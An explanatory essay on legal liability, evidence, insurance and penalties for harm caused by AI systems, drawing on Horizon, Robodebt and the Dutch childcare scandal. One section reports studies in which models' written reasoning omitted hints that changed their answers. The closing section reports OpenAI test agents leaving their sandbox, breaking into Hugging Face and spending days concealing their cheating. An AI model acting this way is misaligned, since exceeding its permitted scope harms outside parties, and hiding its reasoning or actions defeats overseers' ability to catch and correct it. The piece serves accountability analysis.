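- the input, meaning the letter exactly as the system received it
- the output, and when the system gave it
- the version of the system, including its settings and instructions that day
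- the correct answer, usually from doctors who read the letter without knowing what happened next
- who could have changed the result, such as a nurse who saw the referral or a manager who decided against a second check.

The hospital and the developer hold most of this information. Running the letter through the system again is a poor substitute for a stored output, because many language models choose their words partly at random. If a model wrongly marks the same letter "routine" in three runs out of ten, a single rerun has a 70 per cent chance of not reproducing the error. Once the developer has retired that version of the model, nobody can rerun it.

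Even a complete record may not prove that the mistake changed the outcome. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), an English doctor had wrongly told a man that a lump was harmless, which delayed his cancer treatment by nine months. The delay cut his chance of a cure from 42 to 25 per cent. Civil courts decide on what is more likely than not, and he would probably not have been cured even with prompt treatment, so the House of Lords rejected his claim by three votes to two. Some American states would compensate him for the 17 percentage points he lost.

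### Horizon

Institutions can make a system's errors much harder to prove by assuming that the system is right. The British Post Office did this with Horizon, the accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters run most of these branches, and the Post Office held them responsible for shortfalls in their accounts.

Horizon created some of the shortfalls itself. In 2015 a subpostmaster recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash, and when the screen did not move on, she kept pressing "enter". Horizon recorded the delivery four times, so her branch appeared to be missing £24,000. Horizon had other bugs, and Fujitsu's staff could also change branch accounts remotely.

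Between 1999 and 2015, courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting on Horizon evidence (Mayer Brown, 2025). The Post Office brought many of the prosecutions itself. According to Computer Weekly, defendants had to tell the jury what was wrong with Horizon but could only point to the shortfalls. The Post Office also sued Lee Castleton over a shortfall of about £26,000. He lost in 2007 and went bankrupt after the court ordered him to pay £321,000 in costs.

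The Post Office had information that could have helped the defendants. *Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry Report vol 1* (Jones, 2025) quotes the public inquiry's finding that a number of senior and junior employees knew, or should have known, that the original Horizon system could make errors. In 2021 the Court of Appeal found that the Post Office had failed to disclose such problems and had in effect reversed the burden of proof. An Act of Parliament quashed the convictions en masse in May 2024.

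The public has paid most of the compensation because the government owns the Post Office. In 2019, 555 subpostmasters settled a group lawsuit for £57.75 million, but legal and funding costs took about £46 million of it. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) describes the later claims process as slow and adversarial. By the end of July 2026, more than 13,300 claimants had received about £1,666 million (*Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026*, 2026). In June, members of Parliament were still urging Fujitsu to make an interim payment (*Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*, Morning Star). The police are waiting for the inquiry's final report before recommending charges (*Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*, Post Office Scandal). In July, the inquiry's chair said he was still completing five of the report's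 volumes.

### The English presumption about computers

English courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Until 2000, anyone relying on computer evidence in a criminal case had to show that the system was working properly. Parliament then repealed that requirement, as the Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* recounts.

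The presumption's role in the Horizon cases is less clear than campaigners sometimes suggest. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says that, as far as its author knows, nobody quoted the presumption in a subpostmaster's case. But prosecutors would have had little reason to quote a rule that everyone took for granted. Abolishing it would have made the Post Office prove more, while honest disclosure would have given defendants material for their defence even with the presumption in place.

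The government asked for views on reform in January 2025. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed replacing the presumption with a test. Unchallenged computer evidence would remain admissible, but where someone could reasonably challenge it, the court would have to be satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew the amendment after the minister offered to change the rules of criminal procedure instead, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, said that French, German and Indian courts demand more proof of reliability and that this has not stopped their criminal trials from functioning. He also objected that new rules would leave the presumption itself in place.

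The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Minutes* (2026) record its concern on 1 May about "potentially severe consequences" if someone had to prove in every case that a computer worked. The committee approved a narrower change, concerning hearsay and direct evidence from the same computer system, for ministers to discuss with the peers who had taken part in the debate. Its next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, did not change the part on hearsay. The committee's concern is reasonable, since phones and card readers produce evidence in a great many trials. A court could still require more proof that a complicated system worked when its output is the main evidence of guilt. Criminal rules would not help someone like Castleton, whose case was civil.

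In the United States, a proposed Rule 707, which U.S. Courts (2025) published, would hold machine output offered without an expert witness to the same standard of reliability as expert testimony, but would exempt simple scientific instruments. In May 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026) recommended no action pending further study of a revised version.

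### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was wrong even when the software worked as its designers intended. From 2015, the government compared people's welfare records with the annual income recorded by the tax office. It divided that income by 26, assumed they had earned the average every fortnight, and treated any excess over what they had declared as evidence of overpayment.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, lost the job, and correctly declared no income while on benefits for the other half. Robodebt would average the year's earnings to A$1,000 a fortnight and calculate that the person had failed to declare that amount in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits.

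In the letters, the government asked people to explain the difference, sometimes by finding payslips that were several years old. If they couldn't, it used the average to calculate the debt. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averages could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not learn from them. In 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated from averages was unlawful.

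The court later put the total debts claimed at A$1.76 billion, from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this, which it refunded. It also cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023, and in 2024 the public service commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had breached their code of conduct.

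### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority combined a harsh rule with a flawed way of choosing whom to investigate. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs. If they could not prove that they had paid their full share, or had made some other small mistake, the authority could reclaim the entire year's childcare benefit. A missing €500 could lead to a demand for €10,000.

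From 2013 a self-learning model helped choose which applications officials would check. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International found that officials received no explanation of why the model had given an application a high risk score. Parents therefore could not find out what suspicion they had to answer, and the officials handling their cases often could not have told them. The highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing repayments until 2019.

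Mark Rutte's government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the data protection regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data. Prosecutors declined to bring criminal charges. By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000, and taxpayers again bore the cost.

### What carries over to AI

These were mostly failures of conventional software and simple rules. Only the Dutch case involved machine learning, and there the repayment rule caused much of the harm. An expert with access to Horizon's code could find the fault, and anyone could find Robodebt's error by checking the arithmetic by hand. When a neural network misreads a referral letter, there may be no faulty line of code or written rule to check.

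The imbalance of information carries over to AI. According to Parallel Parliament's record of the March 2026 debate, Baroness Kidron asked how someone could contest a system's output without proper access to the system. She also argued that presuming computers are reliable makes less sense now that AI can produce plausible falsehoods. AI does have one advantage as evidence, because an expert can do something impossible with a doctor and run the old version thousands of times on slightly different letters, if the developer keeps it.

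### Logs, disclosure and the burden of proof

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically. Developers and deployers will generally have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. That may be too short for a patient who learns of a missed cancer a year later. Patients in England normally have three years to sue from when they knew or should have known of the injury, so it would make sense to keep medical logs at least that long.

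Claimants need access to a system's logs to use them as evidence. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and under the EU's product liability directive, a product is presumed defective if the company does not comply. The Post Office already had a duty to disclose, which shows why a penalty for failing to do so matters. Cockburn (2026), in *Accountability Is A Design Property*, suggests that regulators presume against the operator or supplier when evidence is missing. Cockburn, who works for an engineering company, also wants each organisation's responsibilities to match what it can change, and wants claimants to have a specialist route to redress with its own technical experts.

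Reversing the burden of proof can make a company pay for harm it did not cause. Suppose the hospital has no logs. Its system missed 100 patients, and another 300 became seriously ill even though the system had sorted them correctly. If the hospital has to prove in each case that the system was right, all 400 patients might win. At $50,000 each, the hospital would pay $20 million, although its system caused only $5 million of harm. With good logs, it could show which 300 cases the system got right. The rule is therefore fairest when the company could easily have kept the evidence.

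Sometimes the event itself is enough evidence of fault. In an English case from 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by, and the court inferred negligence because barrels do not normally fall from windows if people take care. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that a court could likewise infer fault when a self-driving car runs a red light, without examining the car's data.

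This works for a red light because everyone knows what the car should have done. It would help less with the referral system. Even a hospital that runs every worthwhile check misses 50 urgent cases a year, so one missed case is weak evidence of carelessness. The fact that a car ran a red light also doesn't show whether the carmaker, a sensor supplier or a software company was at fault.

### Chains of agents

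Identifying the responsible company is harder when several AI agents share a task. Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog in 2026, describes a coordinating agent that chooses specialist agents from other companies during the task. No person chooses the combination, and the deployer may not know which agents took part.

Suppose company X's agent coordinates the hospital's referrals. It sends a letter to Y's agent to summarise, then sends the summary to Z's agent to judge. The summary leaves out the patient's weight loss, and Z's agent reasonably marks it "routine". Y can argue that its summaries are accurate enough for ordinary use and that X should have passed on the full letter. X can blame the summary, and Z can show that its agent judged correctly on what it received. All three agents may have passed their own safety tests.

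A patient needs the messages between the agents to establish what went wrong. Srinivasan wants the law to require a record of every handoff, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. Each agent would also need an identity that others can verify, because a log is little help if nobody can connect the agent to a company.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, would go further and calculate each party's responsibility. They define the causal contribution of party p as

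κ = Pr(harm | what happened) − Pr(harm | the same events without p's relevant decisions).

In the example, suppose the chance of harm was 90 per cent. If a complete summary would have reduced it to 10 per cent, Y's contribution is 0.8. If passing on the full letter would have reduced it to 20 per cent, X's contribution is 0.7. The contributions total more than 1 because either change could have prevented most of the harm. Hu and colleagues therefore assign responsibility in proportion to the contributions. If X and Y together bore all the responsibility, Y would bear about 53 per cent and X about 47 per cent.

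A party counts as responsible only if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm, so the record must also show what each company knew or should have known. Any remaining responsibility falls on institutions, such as regulators or certifiers, that could have closed the gap and did not. The formulas fix the ratio between X and Y but not the size of this remainder, so a court would still have to make the most contentious judgement.

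Investigators also cannot read κ from a log, because it depends on what would have happened if one decision had been different. An expert has to replay the events with that decision changed, which requires working copies of all the agents involved, including any that their developers have since replaced. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that κ is a theoretical quantity that investigators can only approximate.

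Legislators could spare the patient much of this work. Srinivasan's options include making every responsible company liable for the full loss, dividing the loss by fault, or presuming that the coordinating agent's developer is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. Under the first and third options, a patient can sue one company, which can then seek to recover from the others. Dividing the loss by fault could force the patient to prove a case against each company.

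*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) sets out a "Downstream Principle", under which whoever receives an output is responsible for accepting and acting on it, because they could have refused. Burgess holds that an agent's owner is ultimately responsible for it, and that the end user is responsible for choosing to use the chain of agents at all. This makes a defendant easier to find, but a hospital cannot meaningfully refuse an error it has no way to notice. Burgess allows that negligence further up the chain could shift the balance of blame.

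### A model's written reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can leave out what determined the answer, so it may not give a claimant a reliable record of why the system decided as it did. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) on new questions, and wrote justifications that did not mention the pattern.

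In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1's did so 39 per cent of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was usually longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a more detailed explanation is not necessarily more accurate. Newer models may behave differently.

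The evaluation group METR ran a related experiment later that year, using hints so complicated that models had to work through them in writing. The written reasoning almost always revealed the hints. Such reasoning is therefore likely to be better evidence of how a model did a long calculation than of how it made a decision it could reach without writing anything out, such as marking a short letter "routine". Some developers show users only a summary of the reasoning, so a court would need the original text.

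Changing the input is a more direct test. Suppose a woman suspects that the system rated her chest pain as less urgent because of her sex. An expert could run her letter 100 times as written and 100 times with only the patient's sex changed. If the system marked it "urgent" 60 times for a woman and 90 times for a man, her sex lowered her chance of an "urgent" rating, even if it never appeared in the model's reasoning.

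## Disclaimers, warranties and insurance

Few complaints about an AI system reach the stage where an expert reruns it for a court. Before anything goes wrong, the developer and its customer have usually agreed in a contract who bears the loss and the most the developer will pay.

Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, compared 14 documents that set the terms for nine AI coding tools, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and GitHub. The companies typically let users own what the tools produce, but make them responsible for whether it is correct and lawful. Under Anthropic's consumer terms, people use the service entirely at their own risk, including any actions it takes in other software.

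Several companies also require an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses. Replit's users, for example, must reimburse Replit for any loss caused by how they used its platform. OpenAI gives business customers an indemnity for some claims about its systems' output, but not if the customers switched off or ignored relevant safety features.

Most users could recover little even if OpenAI or Anthropic were clearly at fault. Anthropic caps its liability to a consumer at $100 or the amount the consumer paid, whichever is greater. For business customers, both companies' 2025 terms cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions, according to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026).

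Suppose the invented hospital pays its developer $10 per referral, or $1 million a year, under a similar cap. If patients recovered their full $5 million from the hospital, it could recover at most $1 million from the developer, even for mistakes that only the developer could have prevented. The patients did not sign the contract, so the cap does not bind them and they can sue the developer directly. But if the hospital had agreed to indemnify the developer, the hospital would have to reimburse it for whatever the patients won.

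Treude thinks these terms make sense for a tool that a person supervises closely, but is less sure about agents that carry out many steps on their own.

### Bank customers who use AI agents

In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase executives said that customers who use outside AI agents could be liable if an agent used their login details to do something they did not want, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Under JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use*, a customer who lets an agent into the bank's systems is responsible for its errors, even if it misinterprets an instruction or exceeds its authority. The bank did not choose the agent and cannot test it, so this rule is easier to defend than a similar rule for the bank's own software would be.

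The terms leave the bank's legal duties intact, but American law may not help the customer much. Regulation E, a federal rule, normally protects consumers from unauthorised electronic transfers. Under the official commentary in the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, it does not cover someone who gives a relative their card and permission to use it. If the relative takes too much, the customer is fully liable for any transfers made before the customer tells the bank to stop accepting the relative's transfers.

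Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) treats it as largely settled that the same applies to an AI. The text is less clear, because the commentary refers to giving access to a "person", which the rule defines as a human or an organisation. A customer could argue that software is neither, but that might not help, since the rule also defines an unauthorised transfer as one initiated by a "person" other than the customer.

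JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026) also makes the bank's records of a customer's instructions binding unless they contain an obvious error. A customer who believes the bank recorded an instruction wrongly would therefore start at a disadvantage, much as the subpostmasters did with Horizon. The rule makes no difference to a customer whose agent did send the wrong instruction.

### When the law overrides the terms

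In Britain, a company's terms cannot limit its liability to consumers for death or injury caused by its negligence, and software that consumers pay for must be of satisfactory quality regardless of the terms. The EU's product liability directive also overrides such terms. However, it does not cover purely financial losses, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes in discussing JPMorgan, so it would not help someone whose agent emptied their bank account.

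Businesses get less protection than consumers because American courts usually enforce a liability cap that two companies have agreed on, although many states make exceptions for gross negligence or deliberate harm. The hospital would therefore need to negotiate a higher cap before signing.

### A warranty backed by an insurer

A developer that is confident in its system can instead promise to pay if the system performs badly. Munich Re, a German company that mainly insures other insurers, has covered such promises since 2018 through a product called aiSure. In one example from Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a developer guarantees that its software will catch every fraudulent transaction, and Munich Re pays for the losses from any the software misses. In another, a carmaker insures itself in case the error rate of its AI quality inspections rises above a threshold.

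In February 2026, Munich Re and the insurer Mosaic launched AI insurance for developers that covers up to 15 million US dollars, euros or Canadian dollars. Mixides (2026), in *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*, reports that the insurers settle claims using measured performance data, without a long investigation. The policy leaves outages, data breaches and careless deployment to the developer's other insurance.

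A warranty for the referral system might specify:

- **The measure:** the number of urgent referrals that went into the routine queue during the year, as counted by independent doctors from patients' later records.
- **The threshold:** 120 misses, which is 20 more than the system normally makes.
- **The payment:** $50,000 for each miss above the threshold, up to $15 million.

If a faulty update tripled the misses to 300, the hospital would receive $50,000 for each of the 180 misses above the threshold of 120, or $9 million, without having to show that anyone was careless. In a normal year it would receive nothing, although 100 patients would still have waited in the wrong queue. The patients would benefit from the $9 million only if the hospital passed it on or they successfully sued. The threshold includes a margin of 20 because misses vary by chance. Without it, chance alone would trigger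 a payment in nearly half of all years.

Hua and colleagues propose a warranty for AI agents in which the developer deposits money in advance to cover claims. The developer commits to precise rules for the agent, such as never emailing anyone outside a given list. A user who suspects a violation files a claim, and an independent verifier checks the agent's log. If the developer does not produce a matching log within three days, the user gets paid.

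After the researchers changed the agents to keep more structured records, their program caught 79.8 per cent of the test runs in which an agent broke a rule. It also wrongly flagged 7.4 per cent of the runs in which no rule was broken. If one run in 100 broke a rule, the program would flag about 80 real violations and 730 false ones in 10,000 runs, so a developer could end up paying mostly for violations that never happened. Users would have to file claims over the wrongly flagged runs and would risk losing a deposit if a claim failed, but the verifier would approve those claims. The scheme also works only with rules that a program can check, so it could not cover a promise to recognise urgent referrals.

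### Why AI is hard to price

An insurer has to charge enough to cover the average payout, its running costs, and the cost of holding enough reserves for a bad year. Munich Re examines how a developer builds and updates its model, then uses past performance data to estimate how often the model will underperform.

For the hospital's warranty, past data would show that ordinary bad luck costs the insurer only about $5,000 a year on average. The risk of a faulty update is much harder to estimate. A 1 in 50 yearly chance of one adds $180,000 to the average annual payout, and a 1 in 10 chance adds $900,000. Ten years without a faulty update would show only that the yearly chance is below about 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Few AI products have existed that long, and their developers keep changing them.

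Insurers also rely on spreading risk across many customers, which works poorly when the customers share a model. Suppose 40 hospitals like this one each pay about $185,000 a year for the same warranty, and each has a 1 in 50 chance of a faulty update in any year. If they all used different systems that failed independently, five or more would have a faulty update in the same year only about once in 800 years. But if all 40 use one model, an update that triples the model's misses for a year causes 8,000 extra misses and $400 million of harm. The insurer would owe $360 million, or nearly 49 years of premiums. If the developer instead had one policy with a limit of $15 million, the payout would cover less than 4 per cent of the harm.

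Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* points to the industry's reliance on a few underlying models. Some insurers are discussing exclusions for events in which one model causes losses at many organisations, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026).

### Exclusions since January 2026

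Until recently, most business insurance covered losses from AI because the policies did not exclude them. Insurers call this "silent AI", after "silent cyber", the cover they once provided for hacking without having priced it.

In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes general liability cover for injury, property damage and certain other harms, such as defamation, "arising out of" generative AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that the definition of generative AI includes any machine-learning model that can create content or responses. A referral system built on a language model would probably qualify, even if it produced only a one-word label such as "routine". Hospitals normally insure against malpractice separately, so the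 exclusion would not necessarily affect a claim over a missed cancer.

The exclusion can apply even when AI played a small part. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes (2026) gives the example of a builder who uses AI only for one estimate. If that estimate contributed to a later accident, the insurer could refuse to pay.

Nobody seems to know how many policies contain these exclusions. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state-level records of AI exclusions by the end of July 2026, up from none a year earlier, and 2,369 were already in force. These records are filings with state regulators, so an insurer that files in 40 states presumably adds 40 records. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed by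 April, but a filing only allows an insurer to use the wording. Even one of the people who wrote the exclusions, interviewed in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), did not know how many insurers were using them.

Insurers also have reasons not to exclude AI, since customers who use it throughout their business may not want a policy that leaves it out. Insurers that sell cyber cover have mostly clarified their wording instead of excluding AI. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

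Exclusions for hacking eventually helped create a separate cyber insurance market, now worth about $15 billion a year. AI risks may be harder to insure separately. Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI* points out that a cyber loss usually comes from a distinct event, such as a data breach, while an AI system's output becomes part of a company's advice or hiring decisions.

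A few specialists sell separate AI insurance. Testudo, which launched in January 2026, insures companies against lawsuits over their use of generative AI. Armilla requires repeated assessments of the models it insures, and the start-up AIUC combines insurance for AI agents with a certificate based on outside testing. For now, these policies are small compared with what a failure that affects many policyholders at once could cost.

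### Companies that cannot pay

Suppose the developer whose model serves the 40 hospitals has only $20 million and no insurance. If a court ordered it to pay for all $400 million of harm from the faulty update, it would go bankrupt, and each patient would receive about $2,500 of a $50,000 loss.

The shortfall also weakens the developer's incentive to take care, as Shavell showed. Suppose more thorough testing of updates would cost $2 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a faulty one from 1 in 50 to 1 in 100. The tests would prevent an average of $4 million of harm a year but save the developer only $200,000, or 1 per cent of its $20 million.

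Compulsory insurance could fix both problems. If the developer had to buy cover for the full $400 million, an insurer could charge it $4 million a year less if it ran the tests, which would make them worthwhile for the developer. But this works only if the insurer can check that the tests are good. Otherwise, insurance may make companies less careful. Cohen and Dehejia (2004) found that insuring more drivers in the United States led to more traffic deaths. A mandate could also amount to a ban if no insurer would sell that much cover.

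Another worry is that insurers would lobby to limit the liability they have to pay for. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) responds that insurance also tends to increase the damages courts award, and cites research that found that insurers had surprisingly little influence on the major liability reforms of the 1970s and 1980s.

The American nuclear industry pools the risk of accidents. Each operator of a large reactor must buy $500 million of insurance, and if an accident causes more damage than that, all of them must contribute, for a total of about $16 billion. In exchange, the law caps their liability at roughly that amount, so the public might have to bear any damage above it. A similar pool for AI developers would give each of them a reason to care about the others' safety.

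A compensation fund can pay victims even if the responsible company has closed or nobody can identify it. Since 1988, the United States has used a tax on each dose to compensate people injured by certain vaccines, without requiring proof of fault. If the 40 hospitals paid $50 per referral into such a fund, it would raise $200 million a year, enough to compensate all 4,000 patients whom the system normally misses. However, the fund would need $600 million in the year of the faulty update. A flat charge would also give developers no reason to improve, because careful and careless ones would pay the same, so the charge would have to rise with each system's measured misses.

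### Whether insurers will act as regulators

Some people expect insurers to make AI safer while protecting their own money. *Operational Agency* (2026) predicts that insurers will audit AI systems and refuse to cover unsafe designs. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) goes further and calls insurance the most powerful institutional lever for governing AI, arguing that a system nobody will insure is commercially unusable. It also argues that insurers already enforce discipline in every safety-critical industry.

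Insurers have a mixed record of improving safety in other fields. In the nineteenth century, the Hartford Steam Boiler company sent engineers to inspect the boilers it insured. In the 1980s, American anaesthetists studied insurers' malpractice files and found many injuries that better monitoring could have prevented. The profession adopted monitoring standards, some insurers gave discounts to doctors who followed them, and injuries and premiums both fell. Better equipment and training probably helped too.

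Malpractice premiums depend mostly on a doctor's specialty and location, so a careless doctor often pays about the same as a careful one. Baker and Griffith (2010) found that firms insuring company directors against lawsuits did almost nothing to monitor how those directors ran their companies. In 2021, researchers at the British defence institute RUSI concluded that cyber insurance had not improved security as much as hoped, although insurers became stricter as ransomware losses grew. In aviation, public authorities certify aircraft and investigate crashes, so insurance accounts for only part of the industry's safety.

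Insurers seem to do best when they can see whether a customer takes a precaution and know from past claims that it works. For the referral system, an insurer could require the developer to try each update at two hospitals for a month. If the hospitals checked the results promptly, a faulty update would cause about 33 extra misses before they stopped it, instead of 8,000.

An insurer would require the trial only if it expected to pay for the misses. If patients claimed as rarely as they did in New York in 1984, the 8,000 extra misses would lead to about 120 claims and cost an insurer around $6 million. A warranty that pays for every miss above a threshold would give the insurer a much stronger reason to require the trial, because payment would not depend on patients discovering the mistake and suing. Governments might also rely on insurers and never develop the expertise to regulate AI themselves,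 as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* acknowledges.

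## Blame and penalties

An insurer or a compensation fund can pay a patient even if nobody did anything wrong, but punishment normally requires someone who deserves it. For most serious crimes, a prosecutor must prove a guilty state of mind as well as a forbidden act. When an AI system causes the harm, the prosecutor may be able to prove the act but not the state of mind.

### The responsibility gap

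In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". On the traditional view, people are to blame for what a machine does only if they could control it and foresee its behaviour. The maker of a lift with fixed rules meets both conditions. But a lift that learns its own rules from a building's traffic may do things its makers neither chose nor could have predicted, and Matthias thought it unfair to blame them for what it does in those cases.

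Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applies the problem to war. Suppose an autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers had warned that it might choose the wrong targets, and the commander did not choose this one. The machine cannot suffer, so Sparrow thinks nobody can punish it. He concludes that armies should not use such weapons, because someone must be able to answer for deaths in war.

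John Danaher (2016) described a "retribution gap". Victims often want to see a wrongdoer punished, and money does not satisfy that wish. As machines cause more of the harm, fewer people will deserve that punishment. Danaher worries that the public will blame scapegoats, though he notes that opponents of retribution might welcome the change.

The size of the gap depends on what counts as foresight. The developer of the hypothetical referral system expects it to miss about 100 urgent cases a year, but can't say which ones. Nobody is to blame if blame requires foreseeing which patient will be harmed. But if it's enough to know the kind of harm and roughly how often it happens, the developer meets that requirement, and knows more about the system's mistakes than most doctors know about their own.

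### Replies to the gap

Johannes Himmelreich (2019) argues that Sparrow's commander does have control, because the weapon harms nobody unless the commander sends it. Commanders already answer for operations in which they do not choose each shot. Daniel Tigard (2021) argues that holding someone responsible includes asking for reasons and demanding change as well as blaming them. People can direct these demands at developers and deployers, and can restrict or correct the machine itself.

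These replies work well when deploying the system was a bad decision. But if the referral system misses half as many urgent cases as the hospital's staff would, choosing it was a good decision, and it is hard to see who deserves blame for any one of its 100 misses. Medicine has always had errors that are hard to blame on anyone, because careful doctors make mistakes too.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) think people have confused four gaps, which need different remedies. In the hospital they would look like this:

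- **Culpability:** nobody deserves blame for the missed case. Clearer duties for developers and managers would help.
- **Moral accountability:** the nurse cannot explain to the patient why the referral went into the routine queue. A system that gives usable reasons would help.
- **Public accountability:** officials cannot explain the hospital's choice of system to citizens. Records and outside scrutiny would help.
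- **Active responsibility:** the engineers do not see preventing missed cases as their job. Training and better-designed workplaces would help.

Someone can also take responsibility without being at fault. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. We expect him to feel something that a bystander would not, and would think less of him if he shrugged it off. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens (2015) propose making this formal by having a senior person agree in advance to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does.

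Utah's named physicians have similarly agreed to answer for prescriptions they never see. It is fair to make someone explain, apologise or pay because they agreed to this in advance, but such an agreement is a poor basis for prison, since a company could then hire a person to take the punishment.

### What a penalty can do, and to whom

A penalty can deter people from causing harm, give wrongdoers what they deserve, or take away the means of repeating the harm. Which of these it achieves depends on who is penalized.

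A company can lose money, customers and permission to operate, so penalties can deter it. But shareholders bear the cost of a fine, while the managers who took the risk may already have left with their bonuses. Penalizing managers punishes the people who make the decisions and comes closer to satisfying a wish for retribution, but it can also lead them to hide problems.

Fining a public hospital for an error by a system it deployed is awkward because the money comes out of patient care. Taxpayers have similarly borne most of the cost of the Post Office Horizon scandal. A licensed user can lose their career over an error they may have had little control over, and the modest sanctions on lawyers who file invented citations do not appear to deter others much.

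Authorities can order a company to withdraw or retrain a system. Developers already use numerical "penalties" in training to make unwanted outputs less likely, and retraining after an accident works the same way. Retraining can prevent a repeat of the accident, but it gives victims no retribution unless the system can suffer. Withdrawal also does harm if the people who take over make more mistakes than the system did.

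### How large a penalty should be

Economists have a simple rule for penalties meant to deter. If an act causes harm H and the authorities trace it to the company with probability p, the company expects to pay p × F, where F is the penalty. For that to equal the harm,

F = H / p.

If a company causes a $50,000 harm, and such harms are traced to it one time in four, the penalty should be $200,000. Over four such harms, the company pays once, and that payment equals the total harm. The victim in the traced case needs $50,000 of it as compensation, and the state could take the rest.

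The rule produces very large penalties when victims rarely claim. At the 1984 New York claim rate of 1.53 per cent, the penalty for a $50,000 injury would be nearly $3.3 million. Few people would think a single mistake deserved that. American courts would probably not allow it as punitive damages either, because the Supreme Court held in 2003 that such awards should seldom reach ten times the compensation.

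A company that reports its own mistake should pay less than one that is caught, because reporting makes detection certain. Suppose a company that hides a harm has a one in four chance of being caught, and that it pays $50,000 if it reports the harm and $200,000 if someone else traces it. Hiding the harm then costs $50,000 on average, the same as reporting it, so any penalty above $200,000 for hiding makes reporting cheaper.

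Legislators seldom use the formula. The EU's AI Act, for example, caps most fines at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover (whichever is higher, for large companies). Neither cap depends on the harm or the chance of detection. Axios reports that European regulators can already fine companies that fail to disclose certain AI interactions or label AI-generated content, while the rules for high-risk systems are still to come.

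### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models, while OpenAI was testing how well the agents could hack. KQED explains that OpenAI had told them to hack within the test, but not to leave the test environment or break into another company. The agents reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test.

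*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, described the scale of the break-in to a Senate subcommittee. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, of which roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board and about 700 took part in the break-in. The agents spent days trying to conceal that they had cheated. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without help, days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents.

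Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, used OpenAI's disclosures to reconstruct what the company knew and did:

| Date | Events |
|---|---|
| 26 May | A team at OpenAI noticed an agent with internet access that the rules did not allow, but shut nothing down |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
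| 5–7 July | A second alert revealed that agents had compromised an internal system; OpenAI made partial fixes and resumed the tests |
| 10–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
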